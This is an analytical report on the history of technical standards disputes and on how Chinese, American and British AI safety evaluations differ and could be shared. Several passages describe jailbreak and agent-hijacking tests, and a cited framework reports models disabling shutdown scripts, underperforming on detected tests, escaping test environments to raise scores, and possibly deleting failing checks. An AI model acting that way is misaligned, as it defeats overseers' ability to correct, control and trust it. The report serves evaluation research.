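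On 26 November 2003, Chinese authorities announced that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless network equipment in China that didn't comply with WAPI. They later gave foreign companies until 1 June 2004. WAPI's encryption algorithm was a state secret, and the government authorised only eleven Chinese companies to use it, including Huawei and Lenovo. A foreign manufacturer therefore had to reach a production agreement with one of these companies, often a competitor. Broadcom, the largest maker of wireless network chips, feared this would expose its designs. Intel announced in April 2004 that it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI.

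The IEEE, the engineering association that writes the standard behind Wi-Fi, had offered to include WAPI in its security upgrade, 802.11i. The American government treated the mandate as a trade barrier. *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), a presentation for an American industry group, quotes a letter from three cabinet-level officials to the Chinese government. They warned that the mandate would make Chinese products incompatible with international standards, "isolating China from the larger world market for these types of devices".

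China also lacked products to replace the ones it was about to ban. Gao found that only one company, Founder, had obtained a certificate for WAPI equipment by April 2004. According to two ministry officials, Founder's access points cost too much to produce and did not work with existing Wi-Fi devices. On 21 April, at a trade meeting in the United States, China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely. The United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for "market economy status" at the World Trade Organization.

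The security argument for the mandate would soon have stopped applying anyway. On 24 June 2004, about three weeks after the ban would have taken effect, the IEEE approved 802.11i, a new standard that fixed the flaws that had justified WAPI.

China then tried to make WAPI an international standard through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese experts due to attend a meeting in Florida in November 2004. The Chinese delegation walked out of the next meeting, in Frankfurt, when the organisers took WAPI off the agenda. In March 2006 ISO's members voted on the two proposals separately. Only 22 percent supported WAPI and 86 percent supported 802.11i, according to documents described by InformationWeek. Some members objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors and had not disclosed its algorithms, and that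 it seemed incompatible with 802.11i. China appealed, but its delegates walked out of the appeal meeting too, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006).

WAPI seems to have lost a good deal of support because its encryption algorithm was secret. China declassified the algorithm in January 2006, when the five-month ballot was already well under way. According to the Linux Wireless wiki, China resubmitted WAPI in 2009 and a majority voted for it in January 2010, but the American and British standards bodies were the main opponents. China still withdrew the proposal in 2011.

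WAPI survived inside China after its mandate was suspended. The suspension didn't prevent the government from telling its own offices, in December 2005, to give priority to Chinese wireless technology. From about 2009, Chinese regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. Foreign phone makers could accept this because a phone with both standards still worked everywhere else.

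### From a Chinese 3G standard to a common 5G

China's third-generation mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, had similar aims. FierceWireless' *China's wireless encryption standard rejected* described both standards as ways to rely less on foreign technology and strengthen Chinese companies. Most 3G networks used one band of radio frequencies for sending and another for receiving. TD-SCDMA, which the state-owned company Datang developed with Siemens, used a single band and switched rapidly between sending and receiving, so an operator could give more time to downloads when customers needed it.

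The Chinese government issued no 3G licences until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first 3G network opened. It apparently waited to give the Chinese standard, TD-SCDMA, time to mature. It then assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and foreign standards to two smaller rivals. China Mobile's customers had fewer phones to choose from as a result. Apple didn't sell an iPhone for the network until January 2014.

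The fourth-generation standard, LTE, included both methods. An operator can use separate bands for sending and receiving or one band that alternates between them, and most of the design is the same for both. Chip makers could therefore support both in one phone at little extra cost. LTE was developed by 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies from Europe, North America and Asia that includes China's. China promoted the single-band version and kept the part of TD-SCDMA that it valued most, without a separate standard.

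By the time of 5G, the differences had almost disappeared. *U.S. Commerce Dept NO-OP rule* (Freifeld and Weissberger) reports that in June 2020 Nokia, Ericsson, Qualcomm and Samsung asked a working party of the International Telecommunication Union to delete China's separate 5G submission because it was technically identical to 3GPP's. They also asked it to delete South Korea's submission on the same grounds, although Samsung is South Korean.

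Chinese companies had by then gained a stake in the common standard. Huawei ranked first with 3,147 patents related to 5G in January 2020, according to KrASIA's *US to allow companies to work with Huawei on 5G standards*. Critics quoted by Freifeld and Weissberger think the figure exaggerates Huawei's influence, because relatively few of its patents cover technology that every 5G product needs. Still, a company that sells network equipment abroad and collects royalties on the shared standard has little reason to want a national one.

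### The internet protocols against OSI

The networking dispute caused as much division within governments as between them. Researchers funded by the US Department of Defense developed the internet protocols, TCP/IP, in the 1970s with colleagues in Britain and France. These protocols break data into packets that can take different routes, and the computers at each end check that everything has arrived. Many European telephone monopolies preferred the network to set up a path first and guarantee delivery, which left them with more control.

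In 1984 international standards bodies agreed on a rival framework, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which divides the work of a network into seven layers. France, West Germany, Britain and the US Department of Commerce required OSI in government purchasing. Even the Department of Defense planned to move from its own protocols to OSI.

By the late 1980s, TCP/IP had been running on networks for years, while committees were still completing the detailed OSI protocols. Universities could get TCP/IP with a widely used version of the Unix operating system, and its specifications were free, whereas ISO charged for its documents. The internet's engineers also required at least two independent implementations to work together before a specification could advance, which exposed faults that a committee might have missed on paper.

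The American requirement to buy OSI products began in August 1990, and the government dropped it in 1995. By then manufacturers and public agencies had spent most of a decade on products that few customers used. Parts of the official work survived within the winning system. For example, the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity follow X.509, a format from the same effort.

AI evaluators could copy the rule about two implementations. Before governments adopt a procedure for testing models, two laboratories could each run it on the same model using only the written instructions. If they got different scores, they would know the instructions were incomplete.

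### Huawei and the standards meetings

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List on 16 May 2019, so companies needed a licence to supply it with American goods or technology. Discussing controlled technology with a foreigner may also require a licence under the export regulations of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. An American engineer who explained a design in a committee that included Huawei could therefore have broken the law.

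A temporary licence issued days later allowed work on 5G standards in a "duly recognized" standards body, but left companies unsure about other standards. More than two dozen American standards groups, including those behind Ethernet and the HDMI video cable, asked the department for a clear exemption, according to *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (Hill, 2019). Some groups had already suspended Huawei's membership, and others had restricted it to non-technical activities. The groups warned that excluding large companies could lead to competing standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), however, argued that open standards meetings had never needed a licence, because the information exchanged in them is public.

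The US Commerce Department posted an advisory opinion in August 2019, but questions continued. Reuters reported that American engineers sat silently in meetings while Huawei gained a stronger voice (*US Commerce Department said to be drafting rule*, carried by the South China Morning Post). In April 2020, half a dozen senators complained that the restrictions were increasing Chinese influence (*Commerce Department issues rule to allow standards work with Huawei*, RCR Wireless).

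Most of these complaints came from people who wanted the rules changed, and none included a count of the proposals that American firms had lost. But the department eventually accepted the main point, even though it reflected badly on its own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) wrote that uncertainty had led American companies to stop sharing information in international standards bodies, and that those bodies had begun to see the United States as a less suitable place to meet.

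Repairing the damage took three rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), in force from 18 June 2020, let companies share lightly controlled technology with Huawei and its listed affiliates to help develop a standard. The rule also withdrew the advisory opinion. The exemption covered only formal standards organisations, and Andy Updegrove, a lawyer for many such groups, told Reuters that not every industry consortium would qualify. The exemption also did not cover meetings attended by other listed companies.

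U.S. export rules apply to what an American company discloses, regardless of where it meets or who admitted the other members, so its lawyers could keep it from attending even if the committee was open to everyone. This weakens Weissberger's argument that the 2020 rule accomplished nothing, since standards bodies choose their own members and no government can stop other companies from working with them.

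From 9 September 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended the exemption to many other listed organisations and to some software. The exemption still didn't cover provisions under which the bureau had added more than 400 organisations to the list since June 2020. One commenter expected its lawyers to forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed party might appear.

On 18 July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security simplified its approach by removing qualifying standards work from the export regulations, regardless of who takes part. It concluded that the danger of losing American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology. A commenter had raised a concern closer to safety, that companies on the Entity List might not disclose security flaws they discover if they were shut out of common standards.

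That exemption is still in force and has included some space technology since October 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current text covers developing, interpreting and applying a standard, including the procedures for checking that products comply. It applies only if the technology is lightly controlled or falls into certain encryption and space categories, and if the standard is public or intended for publication. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, amends the same part of the regulations, but its summary lists no change to standards work.

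A separate rule may soon extend the restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by listed organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027.

These conditions affect AI evaluation because in March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which tests models, on the Entity List. Under the exemption, an American company could probably discuss a published evaluation protocol with the academy's staff. The exemption would not cover private test questions containing more tightly controlled knowledge about chemical weapons, or a joint procedure that both sides intended to keep secret. American evaluators may therefore find it easiest to work with listed Chinese laboratories on the rules for running and reporting tests.

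### What decided the outcomes

| Dispute | Where state backing held | Linking the two sides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour television | State-controlled broadcasters | Cheap between PAL and SECAM, costly with NTSC | Split lasted until digital broadcasting |
| Wireless security | Chinese government offices and phone approvals | Cheap once one device could run both | 802.11i dominant, WAPI mostly a domestic extra |
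| Mobile telephony | One state-owned operator | Cheap once one chip could handle both methods | Common 4G and 5G standards |
| Networking | Government purchasing, for a few years | Possible, but demand for OSI stayed small | Internet protocols won |

State mandates lasted where the government controlled the main user. France and the Soviet Union could choose a colour television system because they controlled their broadcasters, and China could assign the TD-SCDMA mobile standard to a company it owned. Mandates were much weaker where private buyers could get something better. China had no adequate equipment for its WAPI wireless standard to sell them in 2004, and governments that required OSI network protocols couldn't make them useful to anyone else.

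Export markets gave companies a reason to adopt a common standard, because a laptop or phone is worth more if it works abroad. Television sets mostly stayed in one country, so their makers had less reason to do so. Patents encouraged both separate and common standards. The hope of collecting royalties, or of avoiding paying them to others, helped to motivate SECAM and TD-SCDMA, and later gave Huawei a reason to stay inside 3GPP.

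PAL and SECAM stayed separate because conversion between them was cheap, much as the adoption model predicts for a good converter. In mobile telephony, low costs instead helped the two methods merge into one standard. This seems to be because 3GPP was designing a new generation, so engineers could build in both methods from the start, while European broadcasters only had to convert finished programmes. AI tests go out of date quickly, so evaluators have frequent chances to do what 3GPP did.

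AI tests, however, don't have to connect to each other. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, where systems connect, from regulatory interoperability, where rules deliberately overlap. Shared safety evaluation mostly needs the regulatory kind, unlike colour television, which needed the technical kind. The invented model Heron will run in Rotterdam whether or not evaluators in Shanghai and Maryland use the same chemistry questions. Customers therefore have little reason to demand a common test, so the commercial pressure that helped defeat the WAPI mandate would be weak.

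A split between tests is also harder to notice than a split between wireless standards, which is obvious as soon as someone's laptop can't join a network. A minister who reads that Heron scored 20 percent in one report and 89 percent in another may just believe the more convenient figure.

Commercial pressure would return if a government made passing its own test a condition of sale. Suppose China required foreign developers to submit their model weights to a Chinese laboratory for a secret test. The developers would fear losing their designs, as Broadcom feared in 2004, and Chinese developers would have the same fear if the United States did the same. Publishing the method helped WAPI because good encryption stays secure when everyone knows the algorithm and only the keys are secret. A safety test can't be published in full because some of its questions have to stay private, so each side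 would still have to trust questions it had never seen.

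## What Chinese, American and international safety benchmarks test

Evaluators use "safety test" to mean a test of either conduct or capability. In a conduct test, an evaluator asks a model for something harmful or forbidden and checks whether it complies. In a capability test, the evaluator gives the model a hard task, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and checks whether it succeeds. A high score is reassuring on a conduct test but a warning on a capability test. The Chinese government's standard covers conduct and lists political content first. The British government's evaluators mostly publish results on capability, and their American counterparts at CAISI test both, including political content in Chinese models' answers.

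### China's national standard

In April 2025, China's market regulator and the Standardization Administration of China issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect that November. About forty organisations drafted it, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. They developed it from TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document that already required companies to build a keyword library and banks of test questions. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has translated both documents, and its translators note that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a Chinese document on "AI safety" may cover subversion as well as accidents.

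The standard lists 31 risks in five categories and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Category | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age, health | 50 |
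| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failing the needs of specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The standard's minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must have at least 2,000, so whoever builds it can choose how to distribute the other 870. The bank must cover every language the service supports and change at least once a month. The standard sets these requirements but doesn't supply the questions. Two Chinese companies can both follow it with entirely different questions, so their pass rates would not be directly comparable.

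To test a model, evaluators draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people check the answers. They also use automated tools to check answers to at least 1,000 questions. The model passes if at least 90 percent of its answers in each check contain none of the 31 risks.

Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test whether the model refuses the right questions. Evaluators draw at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other topics. The drafters apparently wanted to stop developers from passing the test with a model that won't discuss China at all.

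A model can fail every question on one topic and still meet a 90 percent pass mark. Suppose a test draws 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000, of which 50 concern national unity. About 25 of those will be in the test. A model that fails all of them but answers everything else acceptably will score about 97.5 percent.

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An evaluator would presumably file instructions for making a nerve agent under terrorism or national security. An answer giving those instructions would lower the score by a tenth of a percentage point, the same amount as an insulting remark about someone's occupation.

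Companies can get help with such tests from a public platform that a testing centre in Shanghai opened in September 2026. It automatically checks models for illegal content, bias and factual errors, according to a notice from the city's economic commission, *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (上海经信委, 2026). The centre promises to judge forbidden outputs correctly at least 95 percent of the time. The remaining errors could decide a close case. If the grader misclassified 5 percent of both acceptable and unacceptable answers, a model with 92 percent acceptable answers would score about 88 percent and miss the pass mark.

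CSET's editors doubt that the authorities can fully enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory. But regulators use it when developers file their services for approval, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk.

### Chinese benchmarks that faded and a new one

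Chinese institutions have also built benchmarks in the strict sense, with fixed questions and scores for several models. In mid-2025, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, checked three of the best-known ones and found that two had not been updated for well over a year. Ding reported the results in *Abandoned?*, an issue of Ding's newsletter, ChinAI.

SuperCLUE, a leading Chinese benchmarking group, published a safety test in September 2023 and last added models to it in January 2024, though it continued to post news of its other benchmarks about every week. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released Flames, a Chinese-language test of a model's values, in November 2023 and last updated the test's page that December.

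The third benchmark came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank. CAICT was still publishing results every quarter, but its tests had narrowed. The first round, in April 2024, included questions about whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. A later round tested resistance to attacks such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. The round for early 2025 covered only hallucination, meaning false statements a model presents as fact. CAICT also didn't publish which company's model earned which score.

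Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh. SuperCLUE had released a separate security benchmark with a police research institute in December 2024, and developers could still run the old tests themselves. Any of the three benchmarks could also have changed since Ding looked. But in 2026 Chinese officials described large gaps in testing, which would be odd if these benchmarks had become the routine checks their makers seem to have intended.

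One of those officials works for the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's research centre on industrial information security. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre began recruiting companies and experts on 13 July 2026 to build a new benchmark, because it considered current frameworks inadequate for complex safety needs. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Its designers plan to combine automated stress tests with human checks, and to test for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

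The new benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard. The ministry's centre helped draft that standard, so it is probably turning the same list into a shared set of tests. Evaluators could then compare companies on common questions, which would fix one weakness of the standard. The shared tests would not by themselves check whether a model can help make weapons or escape control, since none of the six dimensions is about those abilities.

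A second gap is in testing for tampering. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards (央广网, 2026). The national standard already requires developers to inspect their models for backdoors, so his remarks suggest that this requirement has not yet led to regular testing.

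### Chinese tests for catastrophic risk

Chinese researchers test for the dangers that the national standard leaves out. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing risks from the most advanced models. The laboratory then tested models in seven areas, nearly all of them familiar to Western evaluators: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

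The laboratory sorted the results into three zones. A model that crosses a "yellow line", an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. One that crosses a "red line" should not go into use, and its developers may have to stop work on it. In 2025, no model the laboratory tested had crossed a red line. Models have improved so much since then that those results are now weak evidence about danger, but the method would still work if the laboratory kept its tasks hard enough.

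Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks models over time and gives each one a risk index for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The index reflects both capability and safeguards, so a very capable model can score low if it reliably refuses dangerous requests. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, an early account of the platform, reported that the highest index had risen over a year by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. Risk indices for the American GPT and Claude families had stayed low, while those for some Chinese families had risen early and then fallen.

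The newer results are more worrying. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating. After launching a second version of the platform in July, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China* summaries. Changes to the platform could explain some of the increase, so it isn't safe to treat the two sets of figures as one trend.

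Official Chinese guidance now describes many of the same dangers. TC260, the cybersecurity committee behind the national standard, has published a risk framework every year since 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns that models may gain access to systems without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions.

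TC260 cites recent industry reports in which some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down and others deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. Some broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 also warns that AI agents could launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task, and that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. American evaluators share these concerns, and at least some of the incidents involved American models.

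The framework is guidance and sets no test that companies must pass. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed on state television, called it a yardstick that regulators could use when supervising companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The standard that regulators use for approvals covers the political risks, while most of the catastrophic risks are covered in guidance and research. This gives a Chinese developer with a deadline an obvious reason to work on the political questions first.

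Outsiders also see very little of what Chinese developers find. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results published by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The companies may have tested many of these models privately, especially for the regulator, but foreign laboratories can't compare their own results with unpublished scores.

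### What American and British evaluators test

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model did better on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in cybersecurity and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

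Two of the security tests measured how models behaved. To test jailbreaking, the evaluators made overtly malicious requests using a common technique for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. To test hijacking, they planted malicious instructions in material an AI agent would encounter during a task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those running on the leading American models. In one set of trials, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48 percent of attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

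Chinese evaluators could accept most of this content. CAICT has tested prompt injection, the technique used in hijacking, and the ministry's new benchmark will test jailbreaking. Neither test requires the two governments to agree about politics, as long as evaluators choose malicious requests that both countries want models to refuse, such as requests to steal passwords.

CAISI also asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Evaluators checked how often the answers contained inaccurate or misleading claims that match Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such claims as the American models. The rate for V3.1 was 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

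Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI evaluated the Chinese models on instructions in a presidential plan, and compared their cost and popularity as well as their security. The gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large to dismiss, even though a Chinese reader could fairly suspect that a body with this task would choose tests on which DeepSeek did badly. DeepSeek's weights are public, so a Chinese laboratory could try the same kind of attack, but it could not repeat the private benchmarks. CAISI has since tested newer Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains.

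There is also a practical reason to test the politics of Chinese models abroad. *Guided Intelligence*, a report on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese base models struggled to remove official "information guidance", the party's policy of steering public opinion. The report warns that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in products made by other companies. An open-weight model can therefore carry the effects of the Chinese standard to places where the standard has no legal force.

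The British government's evaluators at UK AISI concentrate on what models can do. Their *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology, cyber skills and autonomy. They compare models with scientists at planning experiments and solving laboratory problems, and grade cyber tasks from novice to expert. To study loss of control, they use RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, such as obtaining money and computing power. UK AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could copy itself successfully or would try to unprompted. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests for self-replication, so this may be one of the easier subjects for the two sides to compare.

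### One question about Taiwan

The political tests conflict because their developers disagree about the right answers. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined sample questions marketed as a supplement to China's national standard, which a key body in the drafting process had helped to write. The questions treat Taiwan's democratisation as a topic that undermines national unity, and advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

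Suppose evaluators in Shanghai and Maryland both ask Heron how Taiwan became a democracy. In the table, we assume that the Shanghai laboratory follows the sample questions and the Maryland laboratory uses CAISI's criterion.

| Heron's answer | Shanghai | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan ended martial law in 1987 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996 as it became a democracy | Fail: undermines national unity | Pass: accurate |
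| Taiwan never went through any democratisation, and those who say it did are separatists | Pass | Fail: an inaccurate official narrative |
| Heron declines to answer | Pass if the question is in the bank to refuse, fail if it is in the bank to answer | Repeats no false claim, but counts as censorship if the evaluators measure refusals |

The second answer is close to a real one. When the China Media Project put a question on this subject from the sample set to GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, it replied that "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan". The researchers also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead praised the government's cultural work. Alibaba's model suggested some, but added official programmes and a reminder about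 national unity. All three companies' models were available in China, so developers under the same rules had evidently reached somewhat different results.

Heron might pass both tests by giving the two dates and leaving out the word "democracy". A developer who wanted to sell in both markets would have a reason to train it to answer that way. Both laboratories could then report a pass for an answer that avoided the question.

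A statistical formula can adjust for one test being harder than another, but no formula could resolve this conflict, because an answer that raises the score in Shanghai lowers it in Maryland. Even if one laboratory knew the other's score exactly, it would learn only how often Heron had given answers that it considers wrong.

The China Media Project uses such examples to question whether Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had found a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries, based partly on a pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Singer was writing about catastrophic risks, so the two disagree less than they appear to. But the China Media Project is right about what Chinese developers must show their regulator, and ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge also contributed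 to the standards.

### Common questions in more than one language

AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, is the most developed attempt at a shared conduct test. It covers twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property and weapons capable of mass casualties. MLCommons wrote about 24,000 English prompts and kept half of them private. A model gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". Most of the grades depend on how often the model gives unacceptable answers compared with reference models.

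MLCommons added French to its AILuminate benchmark in early 2025 and published trial results in Chinese a few months later, after working with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. AILuminate has no category for political loyalty or the accuracy of political claims, which makes it easier for both blocs to use. Many of its categories match parts of the Chinese standard, including discrimination, defamation, privacy, copyright, sexual content and bad advice in fields such as medicine. The two sides therefore share many concerns about ordinary harms even though they disagree on political questions such as Taiwan. They may still draw the line in different places within a category. Chinese rules, for example, forbid pornography altogether.

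A model that answers a question safely in one language may answer it unsafely in another. *All Languages Matter* (Wang et al., 2023) tested four models on 14 kinds of safety problem in ten languages, including Chinese. All four gave more unsafe answers in the other languages than in English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. GPT-4 complied with 79 percent of the requests in at least one of those languages, compared with about 11 percent in a group of widely used languages that included Mandarin. The models in both studies are now long out of date. The findings suggest that safety results carry over between English and Chinese more easily than between English and Zulu, but that evaluators still need to test in both English and Chinese.

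Members of the Network tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, in a 2025 exercise led by Singapore. The tests covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The members also found that people still had to check the AI systems that graded the answers, so a difference between an English and a Chinese score can come from the grader as well as the model.

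The gap is much wider for politics. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it calculated a "CCP alignment score" of about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. DeepSeek V3.1 also repeated official claims more than twice as often in Chinese as in English, although NIST cautions against comparing the two models' figures. An American laboratory that tested only in English would therefore underestimate how often Chinese-speaking users read such claims.

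Capability tests probably carry over better. A program that breaks into a computer works or fails whatever language the evaluator used to ask for it, and a chemical reaction is the same in Shanghai and Maryland. A model may still understand instructions better in one language than the other, so evaluators who want to measure its full capability should test it in both languages and report the higher score.

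### Which questions the two sides could share

| Topic | Tests in China | Tests elsewhere | What the two sides could share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI | CAISI, UK AISI | Many practice tasks and their scoring |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI | UK AISI, AILuminate | Topics and methods, but few questions |
| Loss of control | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI | UK AISI | Tasks on self-replication and deception |
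| Jailbreaking and hijacking | CAICT, the ministry's planned benchmark | CAISI | Attack methods, with requests both sides forbid |
| Discrimination, privacy, defamation | National standard | AILuminate | Categories, with some local questions |
| Political content | National standard | CAISI | Almost nothing |

Cyber tasks look like the best place to start shared evaluation. In a common exercise, an evaluator hides a short code in a practice system and the model succeeds if it finds the code, so graders have nothing to dispute. Tests for loss of control are also promising, because the Chinese and American governments both want models to obey shutdown commands and neither gains from a model that deceives its evaluators. However, these tests are less mature, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

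Agreement on biological and chemical misuse is just as strong, but evaluators can share few of their test questions because these have to stay secret and may fall under American export rules. The two sides could still agree on which steps of making a weapon the tests should cover and what kind of help counts as dangerous, then each write their own questions.

Tests of political questions will have to stay separate as long as the two governments want different answers. The same is true of one item in TC260's latest framework, which lists other countries' export controls among the threats to AI safety because they cut off supplies of chips and software. The United States regards those controls as a protection, so no evaluator could write a test of that risk that both governments would accept.

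Laboratories with separate political tests could still share a test of cyber skills, but reporting only a single overall score might prevent this. If the Shanghai laboratory combined Heron's cyber and political results into one score of 91 percent, the Maryland laboratory couldn't tell how much of it came from refusing to help hackers and how much from denying that Taiwan became a democracy. The Shanghai laboratory could publish a score for each topic with almost no extra work, and the Maryland laboratory could then use the cyber score and ignore the rest.

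## Why evaluators get different results for the same model

The laboratories in Shanghai and Maryland could give Heron identical hacking tasks and still report different scores if they used different evaluation protocols or ran different copies of the model. In spring 2026, DeepSeek and CAISI both published scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI estimated that the model was about two months behind American models based on DeepSeek's scores, and about eight months behind based on CAISI's own.

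### How each step can move a score

A model's name can cover several versions. DeepSeek fine-tuned its smaller V4 Flash again without changing the architecture, and the new version overtook the larger V4 Pro on independent tests, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. A score for the earlier V4 Flash is therefore weak evidence of how the later one performs.

Results also depend on how the model is hosted. Many companies host open-weight models, and some store the weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation) or accept shorter inputs. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that two hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Answers can vary even on one host with the randomness setting at zero, for instance because of how the host batches requests.

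Differences in instructions can also affect results. For mathematics, DeepSeek normally asked models to reason step by step, but it gave V4 Pro at its highest setting a longer prompt that asked for a rigorous proof that the answer was valid. That is a reasonable way to find a model's best performance, but it would make a comparison unfair if rivals got only the ordinary prompt.

A model can score much higher when it has tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, V4 Pro scored 37.7 percent without tools and 48.2 percent with web search and the Python programming language, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For longer tasks, evaluators also need agent software, which runs the model in a loop, carries out its commands and returns the results. A capable model can fail because it handles that software badly. Tools also make cheating easier.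 A model with internet access may look up the answers, and one that can edit files may delete the checks it is failing.

The amount of reasoning a model is allowed to do can affect its score more than any other factor. V4 Pro scored 31.7 percent on a February 2026 mathematics contest with extended reasoning switched off, 94.0 percent at the high setting and 95.2 percent at the maximum. On one test of tool use, though, it did slightly worse at the maximum setting than at the high one.

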